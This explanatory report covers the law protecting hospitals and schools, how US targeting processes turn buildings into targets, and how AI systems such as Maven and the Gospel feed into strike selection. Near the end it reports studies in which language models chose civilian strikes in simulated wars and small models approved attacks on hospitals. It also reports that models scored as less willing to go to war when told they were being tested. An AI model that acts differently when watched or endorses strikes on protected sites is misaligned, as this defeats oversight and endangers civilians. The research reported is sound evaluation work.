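# How rules protecting civilian sites erode in AI-assisted strikes, and how compliance is checked

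## What may be attacked, and how a building becomes a target

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, is the body of treaties and custom that limits how armed forces fight. It allows them to attack only military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. All other objects are civilian, including homes, shops and schools in ordinary use. Hospitals and other medical sites have stronger protection than other civilian objects.

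Strikes still hit protected civilian sites. Target drift is the spread of strikes from military objectives to nonmilitary sites, whether by decision, exception or error. Some armed forces now choose targets with the help of decision-support systems, software that gathers data and suggests, ranks or matches targets for the people who approve the strikes. Monitoring, in which people outside the attacking force check its strikes, usually happens afterwards and without access to the attacker's files. Both drift and monitoring depend on the same few rules and on the paperwork a military uses to apply them.

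### The test for a military objective

The main treaty text is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I, which covers international armed conflicts. Under Article 52(2), an object may be attacked only if it meets two conditions. It must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

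A barracks contributes to military action by its nature. A bridge on a supply route may contribute by its location, and a half-built airstrip by its purpose, meaning the use its owner intends for it. For hospitals and schools, current use matters most, because it can turn an ordinary building into a military objective. A school becomes one when a mortar crew fires from its yard. Attacking it must also offer a definite military advantage at the time. If the crew left last month and is not coming back, destroying the school gains the attacker nothing definite, and the building is a civilian object again. A target file that was accurate when written can therefore become wrong as it ages.

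Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (2025) that international law has no category for dual-use objects, a term militaries often apply to power stations, bridges and partly occupied apartment blocks. Each object either is a military objective or is not, and the dispute is over which objects qualify.

Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether a normally civilian place, such as a house, a place of worship or a school, is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. This presumption helps a school that the attacker knows is a school but suspects of military use, but it does little for one that the attacker's records list as a barracks, because nobody reading those records would be in doubt.

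Article 57 covers that case. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and that it is neither civilian nor under special protection. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. How much this target verification demands depends on what "feasible" means. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the most senior US officers, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable given the information reasonably available at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. A headquarters with satellites and three weeks to plan must therefore do more to verify a target than a platoon under fire.

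The legal scholar Natali Gbele explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that no fixed checklist exists. A commander who strikes from a distance has to rely on intelligence services but remains responsible for judging how reliable their information is. The duty also begins before the final decision to strike. Gbele cites the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's report on NATO's 1999 bombing of the country, under which commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

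Even a lawful target may not be attacked if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Lawyers call this rule proportionality.

### Hospitals and schools

The law protects hospitals and schools differently. Articles 12 and 13 of the Protocol give special protection to medical units, which include hospitals, clinics, blood banks and medical stores. A civilian medical unit loses this protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may act only if the warning goes unheeded.

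Article 13 also lists what does not count as a harmful act. Staff may carry light individual weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and sentries may guard the building. Small arms taken from the wounded and not yet handed in may be stored there, and soldiers may be present for medical reasons. A hospital therefore keeps its legal protection when a wounded fighter is in a ward and his rifle is in a cupboard down the hall. Article 12 invites the warring parties to notify each other where their medical units are, but they must spare a unit even if they have not been notified of its location. The defender may never use a medical unit to shield a military objective.

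A school has none of these special protections. It is a civilian object like a shop, and its one advantage is that Article 52(3) names it among the places that benefit from the presumption. Once soldiers use it in a way that meets the two-part test, it becomes a military objective, and the attacker does not have to give the warning required for a hospital. The attacker must still give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless "circumstances do not permit". The hospital warning under Article 13 is compulsory, and circumstances affect only the time limit.

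States have tried to narrow this gap politically through the Safe Schools Declaration, a pledge to protect education during war that opened for endorsement in Oslo in 2015. Endorsing states agree to use guidelines that discourage armed forces from moving into schools, since their presence is the most common ground for attacking one. The declaration is not a treaty, and it adds no warning requirement or penalty. Neither the United States nor Israel has endorsed it.

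### Which rules bind states outside the Protocol

The jurist Fausto Pocar listed the United States, Israel and Iran among the states that had not ratified Additional Protocol I by 2001, and none of the three has joined since. Most of the same rules bind them through the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and customary law. All three are parties to the four Conventions, and the Fourth protects civilian hospitals on nearly the same terms as the Protocol. Under both, a hospital loses protection only if it is used for acts harmful to the enemy and a warning to stop goes unheeded. Customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as law, binds everyone. The definition of a military objective, proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions are widely agreed to be customary, and Gbele in Völkerrechtsblog counts target verification among these rules.

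The agreement did not extend to the presumption of civilian use. The US Department of Defense publishes a Law of War Manual, the legal guidance for all its personnel. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary from the US Military Academy at West Point, the original 2015 text denied that customary international law contains any presumption of civilian status for persons or objects. A companion piece on the presumption quotes the drafters' reason, which was that a defender who could rely on it might stop separating fighters from civilians, putting civilians in more danger.

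In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also added a subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets. The department's general counsel announced the changes in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

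How much this changes is debatable. The manual describes the presumption as the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgment, and it requires only that information "indicates" a military objective. A commentary in Lawfare treats good faith as the real limit, arguing that nobody thinks every doubt bars an attack, but some doubts are so serious that attacking despite them would not be an honest decision. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, however, raises the objection, in an installment on practical concerns, that the department has imposed on all its forces a practice that the Army's own field manual describes as stricter than the law requires. The presumption seems to offer only limited protection against target drift, because information can overcome it, even if that information is a wrong database entry.

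### One building through the US process

The United States has released enough of its rulebooks for an outsider to trace how a building becomes a target. The main ones are the no-strike instruction of 2015 and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for choosing and striking targets. A newer edition has replaced the 2015 instruction, and an August 2026 syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still lists the instruction series as course material for people learning to estimate civilian harm. The steps in targeting overlap in practice and do not always come in order, and AI tools can assist at several of them.

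Imagine a two-story building just inside the wall of an army supply depot. Clerks once worked there. A clinic has since moved in.

The building first appears as an entry in a target database, the official record of sites and their locations and functions that staff use to develop strike targets. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 rules, this was the Modernized Integrated Database. Each entry has an identification number, coordinates and a five-digit code for the site's function, such as 43420 for a medical clinic, 43410 for a hospital or 49610 for a grammar or secondary school. Intelligence analysts choose the code under the supervision of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The agency's medical intelligence center maintains the health codes, and another division maintains the data on schools. At this stage no commander has made a decision, and the entry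 is the only record. But the code determines much of what follows, because the building is now recorded as either a clinic or an office of the depot.

Next, staff who think the building is worth striking nominate it for development as a target. They open an electronic target folder under its identification number, where they file the intelligence, planning and legal material. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016) sets the standards for this work. The folder is the fullest single record of the reasons for wanting to strike the building. Once it has the required data and passes the command's quality control, the building goes on a list of candidate targets.

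Outside intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate by checking that the building is used as the folder describes. Under the 2018 doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, this step is optional. The joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, requests it when a target seems to carry a high risk of mistaken identity or may be dual-use. The doctrine advises against vetting every target because this would strain the agencies and leave less attention for the risky cases. The agencies' answers go on record, but they "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target". The concern about workload is sensible, but a clinic that the database describes as a plain depot office does not look risky, so the commander is less likely to request the vetting that could catch the error.

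A board or similar body then validates each candidate target by checking it against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how the military may use force. The joint force commander is responsible for the result but may delegate the task. A building that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if any attack on it must meet certain conditions, such as a ban on a certain kind of weapon.

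#### The no-strike list

Staff must also check the target against the no-strike list, a military's own list of protected sites that its forces may not attack without a change of status and special approval. This list is separate from the target lists. The commander responsible for a region approves it, and the 2015 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction recommends that a single coordinator manage it. Searching the database for the protected function codes produces a basic version.

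The list has two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes medical facilities, nonmilitary schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams whose collapse would flood civilian areas. Category II includes private housing, markets and most power stations. US policy thus ranks schools with hospitals, which the treaties do not, but the instruction applies the rule about an unheeded warning only to hospitals.

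Whenever the target list or the no-strike list changes, the command must look for sites that appear on both. Under the instruction, if a military base contains a depot and a clinic, the depot goes on the target list and the clinic on the no-strike list. The two may share an identification number, so that only the function code, a suffix and often the name distinguish them. Staff must assume that the clinic is still a clinic unless someone confirms otherwise. These rules depend on someone having recorded the clinic. Comparing the lists is a weak test of the database because the targets and the core of the no-strike list both come from it. A clinic with an office's code will be missing from the no-strike list. The Defense Intelligence Agency does check for wrong codes, mismatched names and misplaced coordinates, and a command may add a site to the no-strike list as a precaution before anyone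 has verified it.

The regional command may also remove a site from the list after assessing that the enemy uses it, in whole or in part, for military purposes. The instruction gives the example of a school where fighters store weapons. The commander or a designated subordinate may then approve the site for attack. The changed code and the amended list remain as the record.

#### From harm estimate to damage assessment

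Trained analysts now estimate the harm to civilians by answering the five questions in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's method: whether someone has positively identified the target, whether protected sites or people lie within range of the weapon's effects, whether another weapon or angle would spare them, how many civilians the attack would probably kill or injure, and whether that harm would be excessive or needs a decision from higher up. The analysis has five levels, and at the last one analysts calculate casualties from population density tables. The imagery should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver.

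Two details in the instruction limit what the estimate can detect. The 90-day rule applies to the imagery used for this analysis and, according to a footnote, sets no standard for updating the database. The analyst is also not primarily responsible for positive identification, and mainly studies the target's surroundings while taking the target itself largely as given. In the clinic's case, the estimate might count families in the houses across the road but leave out the patients.

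Until 2018, US doctrine also included a noncombatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher-level approval. In Defense Daily, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that commanders need something like it to force a discussion of how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method.

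Military lawyers advise throughout the targeting process. The staff judge advocate, the commander's senior lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the commander decides. According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, lawyers review the compiled intelligence in deliberate strikes to determine whether the people in view are lawful targets. The strength of this review depends on lawyers being free to object. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm. These changes are evidence of weaker oversight, but they do not show what any particular lawyer approved.

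Staff merge the nominations into one ranked list, which the joint force commander approves for a set period. Some sensitive targets need approval from a higher authority. CBS News reported that under President Biden, the Joint Staff and the executive branch vetted deliberate strikes. President Trump has since loosened the rules and widened the range of people forces may target. The approved list includes the building but not the reasons for targeting it, which stay in the folder.

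Orders then go to the unit that will carry out the strike, which does its own detailed planning. The duty to cancel still applies if the crew or the headquarters sees that the target is a clinic. Many strikes go through this sequence faster under dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that come up during the current day's operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold these targets to the same general standards but accept that staff may describe them in less detail before the strike. Staff must still check each one against the no-strike list.

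After a strike, the command carries out a combat assessment to judge whether the strike achieved its intended effect. A separate collateral damage assessment covers harm to civilians. A strike that destroys a building as planned can therefore count as a success before anyone has asked who was inside. Which records survive depends on the institution that keeps them. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and had scrapped a records database.

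### Three routes to a nonmilitary site

This process can lead to a strike on a nonmilitary site in three ways. In the first, commanders or their lawyers widen the definition of a military objective to include a kind of object that used to count as civilian, such as a bank or a bakery that helps sustain the enemy's forces. The site then passes validation under the wider definition.

In other cases, everyone agrees that the building is a hospital or a school, but the attacker declares that it has lost its protection because fighters are using it. The attacker should then assess that use and change the building's status, and for a hospital it should also give a warning. An investigator can ask for evidence of each step, and hospital staff can testify if there was no warning.

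The last way a building can become a target is through a wrong record. According to Gbele in Völkerrechtsblog, internal US inquiries reportedly traced the February 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, to outdated data that labeled the school a military site. Widening the definition and declaring protection lost are decisions about a building's category, and someone can answer for them, but when the record is wrong, nobody has decided that a school may be attacked. The planners believe they are striking a barracks, and each later check that relies on the same record confirms that belief.

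## What AI systems do in target selection, and what has been measured

Decision-support systems can speed up almost every step in the example of the clinic in the army depot, from compiling the intelligence in its target folder to giving the order to fire. A military can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Much of the argument over AI and civilian harm is about that choice.

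### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, which were collecting more drone video than their analysts could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. The project has produced object detectors, which find and label things in images, and the Maven Smart System, a platform where staff view those detections, combine them with other intelligence and act on them.

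According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US command for the Middle East connected Maven to 179 data sources in 2024. Such sources can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The platform shows everything on one map, whereas analysts might previously have walked between terminals with printouts. Its detectors scan incoming images and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and an analyst reviews the label. When a user selects the object, the platform proposes aircraft or launchers that could hit it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

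In a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, soldiers confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). An officer told Army Times that passing a target to the weapon took 743 minutes in early training and under one minute a few years later (*This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*).

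The best-documented gain is that targeting needs fewer staff. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises. She reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. She also reports that the platform sends each request up the chain of command for approval. However, these exercises used practice targets, and a tank in the open is far easier to classify than a building whose use is disputed.

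Some of these claims are better supported than others. The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated the selection and weapon-matching steps, and its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that one system now does what used to take eight or nine. The descriptions of many of the listed features come from unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. CSIS also writes that the United States used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. No measurement supports its statement that the platform speeds up decisions without any loss of rigor.

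Language models were added later. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and CSIS identifies Claude as the model behind the platform's language features. Palantir's documents and demonstrations show such a model answering typed questions, working through uploaded documents and proposing courses of action. At least one demonstration, from 2023, was a mock-up of planned features. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the program, said language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. In *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, an unnamed official claims that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

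News reports describe US forces using Claude through the platform in the war in Iran, but the public record does not show what it contributed to any particular strike. Anthropic has since refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. CSIS said it was unclear which model would replace Claude.

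### Israel's Gospel

The Israeli military uses a system called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, to propose buildings and other structures as targets. A separate system, Lavender, rates people as suspected militants. Far less is publicly known about either system than about Maven.

The military confirmed the outline in a November 2023 statement, which described the Gospel as a tool that automatically extracts intelligence and gives an analyst a recommendation. The stated goal was for the machine's recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff until January 2023, said in a 2023 interview that the machine had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

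Accounts of how people used the Gospel come mainly from unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call. One of them said that a person reviewed each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it. The military has not published the system's error rate or review times, so outsiders cannot check that description against data.

A more specific claim about Lavender is that reviewers had only seconds for each decision. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say this is probably wrong. Citing a later news report, they argue that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders partly chose the error rate, which is arguably a more serious failing than careless review.

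### Review time and errors at scale

Two calculations show how the number of targets affects checking. Both use assumed figures, and neither describes what happened in a real campaign.

#### Illustration 1: 1,000 targets in 24 hours

If 20 reviewers shared 1,000 targets and worked for the full 24 hours without a break, they would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes in total, or 28.8 minutes per target. The figure of 20 is an assumption based on the size of the cell in the Army exercises.

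That is enough time to compare a building with a recent image and look up its name on a public map. It is probably too little to ask another agency what goes on inside and wait for an answer. If the reviewers work 12-hour shifts, so that only ten are on duty at once, the time falls to 14.4 minutes. But planners may prepare the targets for the first day of a war weeks in advance, so those targets could have had much longer reviews.

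Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped for a much faster pace, with firing units making 1,000 decisions in an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

#### Illustration 2: a 0.1% error rate

If a campaign struck 13,000 targets and had misidentified 0.1% of them, it would hit 13 wrong sites, even though 99.9% accuracy would be very good by most standards. At an error rate of 1%, it would hit 130 wrong sites.

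A second check that catches nine errors in ten would reduce the 13 to one or two, but only if it draws on different information from the first. If the error rate stays the same, a force that strikes ten times as many targets hits ten times as many wrong sites.

### What an object detector can and cannot see

An object detector learns from images in which people have marked objects such as trucks or tanks. It then returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it detects in a new image. Operators set the minimum score for a detection to appear on the screen. With a lower minimum, the detector shows more of the real tanks but also more farm vehicles mislabeled as tanks.

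A detector cannot identify a building's legal status this way, because that status depends largely on how people are using the building. A school full of fighters can look the same from above as one full of children. A detector can supply evidence, such as a red cross on a roof or a gun in a courtyard, but someone still has to apply the two-part test. If a detector labels a school only as "building", its output will not show that a record wrongly lists the school as a barracks, the kind of error reportedly behind the Minab strike.

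A 2019 strike in Syria shows the gap between detecting an object and knowing what it is. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most US surveillance was watching his compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. On his account, Maven was right that there was a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was inside.

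Public accuracy figures measure only how well a system recognizes objects. In test results released in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training images came largely from deserts, and the system did worse in other terrain. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, cites Manson's book for the finding that the first-generation models scored below 30% in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

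These figures date from 2024, and today's detectors are probably much better. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which soldiers reported problems, such as poor performance in changed weather, and developers corrected them. Newer public claims about Maven are mostly about speed and include no comparable accuracy figure. The 2024 scores also combine different mistakes. Missing a tank and labeling a bus as a tank both lower the score, but the second mistake could lead to a strike on the people in the bus.

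### Automation bias

People are supposed to catch the software's errors, but they may miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the importance of the task warrants. Someone may overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or act on a wrong recommendation. In the case of the clinic in the depot, an analyst might see no warning of a protected site and not check further.

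Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to such advice. They showed pictures of aircraft to 236 West Point cadets and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each plane was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong.

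The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer against the picture, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often.

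Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the public. A simpler possibility is that the cadets were better at the task, so they had less reason to take advice. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the planes correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is close to guessing. Analysts in a targeting cell face a harder problem than the cadets did, because they cannot confirm what a building is used for by looking at the picture again.

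Other research is also mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine relied on online workers with no stake in the outcome. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own jobs. This suggests that trained analysts may be less prone to the bias, provided they have time to work as they normally would. Kahn and colleagues also cite a finding that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software may therefore make fewer mistakes but leave its users less likely to notice those that remain.

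### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a field measurement comes from Somalia. Maven's detectors arrived at Baledogle air base in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi's investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars compared alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The first three rows below give the counts from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the last row is calculated from them.

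| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the 54 additional civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If the average number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, about 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths came from a higher average toll per strike.

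The United States had loosened its rules before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020), although the White House would neither confirm nor deny it. Until then, US forces could target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they judged them a threat to the United States. Under the new directive they could kill anyone they deemed a member, with less prior coordination between agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Shabibi names some of these changes as contributing factors, along with approval of strikes at lower ranks and greater use of contractors.

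Strikes were also increasing before the software arrived. Purkiss (2018), in *Civilian Casualties*, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as in the year before. That year ended only weeks after Maven reached Baledogle. The "before" period in Shabibi's comparison includes about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new, looser ones, while the whole "after" period falls under the looser rules. Those rules could produce the same pattern without any AI, by allowing more strikes and more risk in each.

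The higher share of harmful strikes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the proportions represent about nine strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in five. The comparison also depends on the baseline. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives earlier Airwars totals of 67 US strikes and ground operations under Presidents Bush and Obama, with at least 59 civilian deaths, and 276 in Trump's first term, with at least 134 deaths. By those numbers, the minimum number of civilian deaths per operation fell from 0.88 to 0.49.

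A stronger test would compare the nine months under the new rules before Maven was used with the months that followed, and would separate strikes that used AI from those that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role, and concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The data support that conclusion. They are not good evidence that Maven increased the harm per strike, but they do not rule it out. The study also concerns detectors from 2017, well before the current platform and its language models.

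### Language models in simulated wars

There are no field data on language models, so researchers have tested them in simulated wars. Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included talks, sanctions and patrols, as well as five strike options each for military, dual-use and civilian sites.

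| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Chance of a civilian strike on an early turn (1–4) | Chance on a late turn (10–14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 17.43 | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | about 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 16.83 | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 14.77 | 0.0% | 12.7% |

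Across the three models, the chance of at least one civilian strike on a given turn rose from 2.5% early on to 10.9% in the middle and 25.3% near the end. Expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike also rose, from 16.5 to 27.7. Drinkall took the death figures from the deadliest comparable attacks in a conflict database, so they are useful for comparing models but not for predicting casualties.

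The civilian targets had plain labels, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, so bad records do not explain why the models sometimes chose to attack them. Such choices were rare. With three actions each per turn over 14 turns, six countries could take up to 252 actions, and LLaMA-3.1, the worst of the three models, used fewer than four of them on civilian sites. The dual-use strikes cannot be counted as violations without more facts, because some power stations and bridges are military objectives.

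Drinkall acknowledges that a list of actions in which half were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human comparison, so the rise over successive turns could reflect either a model becoming less restrained in a long exchange or a worsening war in which human players might have escalated too.

Newer models do better on a different test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which scored how often nine models' plans complied with the law of war in 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92.0% of the legal tests, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and they often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Attacks on protected sites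 made up 27% of all violations.

Models that named the relevant legal limit were much more likely to respect it, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to notice the rule. Compressing the small models to save memory lowered their scores, in one case from 31.0% to 7.5%. This matters for equipment at the front, where a large model may be unavailable. The scenarios deliberately contain legal dilemmas, so an 8% failure rate does not mean a model would fail on 8% of an ordinary target list. Three of the nine tested models also did the scoring, using checklists from military lawyers.

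Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to start a war. Adding one sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values cut their average score from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. Time pressure can make models more willing to escalate. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a deadline raised GPT-5.2's median escalation score from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000, while Claude's stayed near 850 with or without one. Neither experiment involved choosing between military and civilian targets, but both suggest that a model's score on an announced test without time pressure may not predict its behavior in a command post.

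### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of these systems argue that the same abilities can protect civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Maven already shows information about the surrounding civilian population on the same map as the target. A detector could plausibly notice people entering a courtyard after the analyst has looked away, and a language model could search health directories for signs that a depot office has become a clinic. Few analysts would have time to do that search for thousands of buildings.

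People also make fatal mistakes by ignoring machines. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Teaching soldiers only to distrust software would make it more common.

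Kahn and colleagues go further and argue that much of what critics blame on the tool is human error, unless a military's own procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without thinking. Commanders decide how certain an identification must be, how many people review it and how much civilian harm is acceptable. In Somalia, the change in rules explains the pattern at least as well as the change in software. This argument is persuasive about who is responsible, but less reassuring about civilian harm, because militaries adopt these systems largely to strike faster and at more targets. If a tool halves the harm in each strike but the military carries out three times as many strikes, total harm rises by half.

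Militaries could in principle use the time that AI saves for verification. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and only 3% analyzing it. Software that assembles the data frees much of that time. But if the same staff must handle ten times as many targets, they have to spend 30% of their time on analysis just to give each target as much attention as before.

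## How the definition of a military target widens

A targeting cell that can handle ten times as many targets has to find more of them, either by looking harder for barracks and missile launchers or by accepting kinds of object it used to leave alone. In the second case, target drift results from the planners' decisions. They know that a building is a bank or a power station, and they strike it because their definition of a military objective has widened to include it.

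The treaty definition has stood unchanged since 1977. Some states have come to read it more broadly, in steps that each look small.

### From fighting the war to paying for it

States generally agree that an enemy may attack an ammunition truck, the factory that made the shells and the depot that fuels the truck, because all three contribute to military action. They start to disagree over an oil well that supplies nothing to the front but whose crude is sold to ordinary buyers, with part of the money used to pay soldiers. Lawyers call such an object war-sustaining, a term that can also cover a bank, a bakery or an export crop.

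US military texts widened the definition early. Hathaway and colleagues cite a 1980 Air Force handbook that allowed attacks on economic targets giving "only indirect support to enemy operations", as long as the support was effective and the attacker could foresee a definite military advantage. The Navy followed in 1989. The Military Commissions Act of 2009 uses the phrase "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability" where the treaty has "military action". The Pentagon's Law of War Manual lists economic objects associated with war-sustaining industries among military objectives, and the United States has applied this category to power stations, oil facilities and banks.

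Supporters of the wide reading point to the American Civil War, when Union forces destroyed raw cotton because it was the Confederacy's main export and so the ultimate source of its arms. They also cite French, British and Russian leaders, who all defended strikes on oil sites held by the Islamic State on the ground that oil sales financed the group. In 2005 a claims commission upheld an attack on an Eritrean power station partly because of the station's economic importance. The legal scholar Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon special counsel, accepted that states had long regarded war-sustaining objects as off-limits but found significant practice of attacking them. Supporters answer the worry that anything might then qualify by arguing that the second half of the test still requires an object's destruction to offer a definite military advantage. In their view, this leaves only sources of money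 that the enemy cannot easily replace and that clearly feed its military action.

Most states and experts reject this reading. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, maintains that the treaty's drafters meant to exclude indirect contributions. Experts who wrote manuals on war at sea, in the air and in cyberspace all considered treating war-sustaining objects as military targets and decided against it, mostly because the link between export revenue and military action is too remote. New Zealand removed a similar passage from its own manual in 2017. Several NATO allies refused when the United States wanted the alliance's forces in Afghanistan to attack poppy production, which helped fund the insurgents. Critics also question where this reasoning would stop, since any business that pays tax helps pay for the army.

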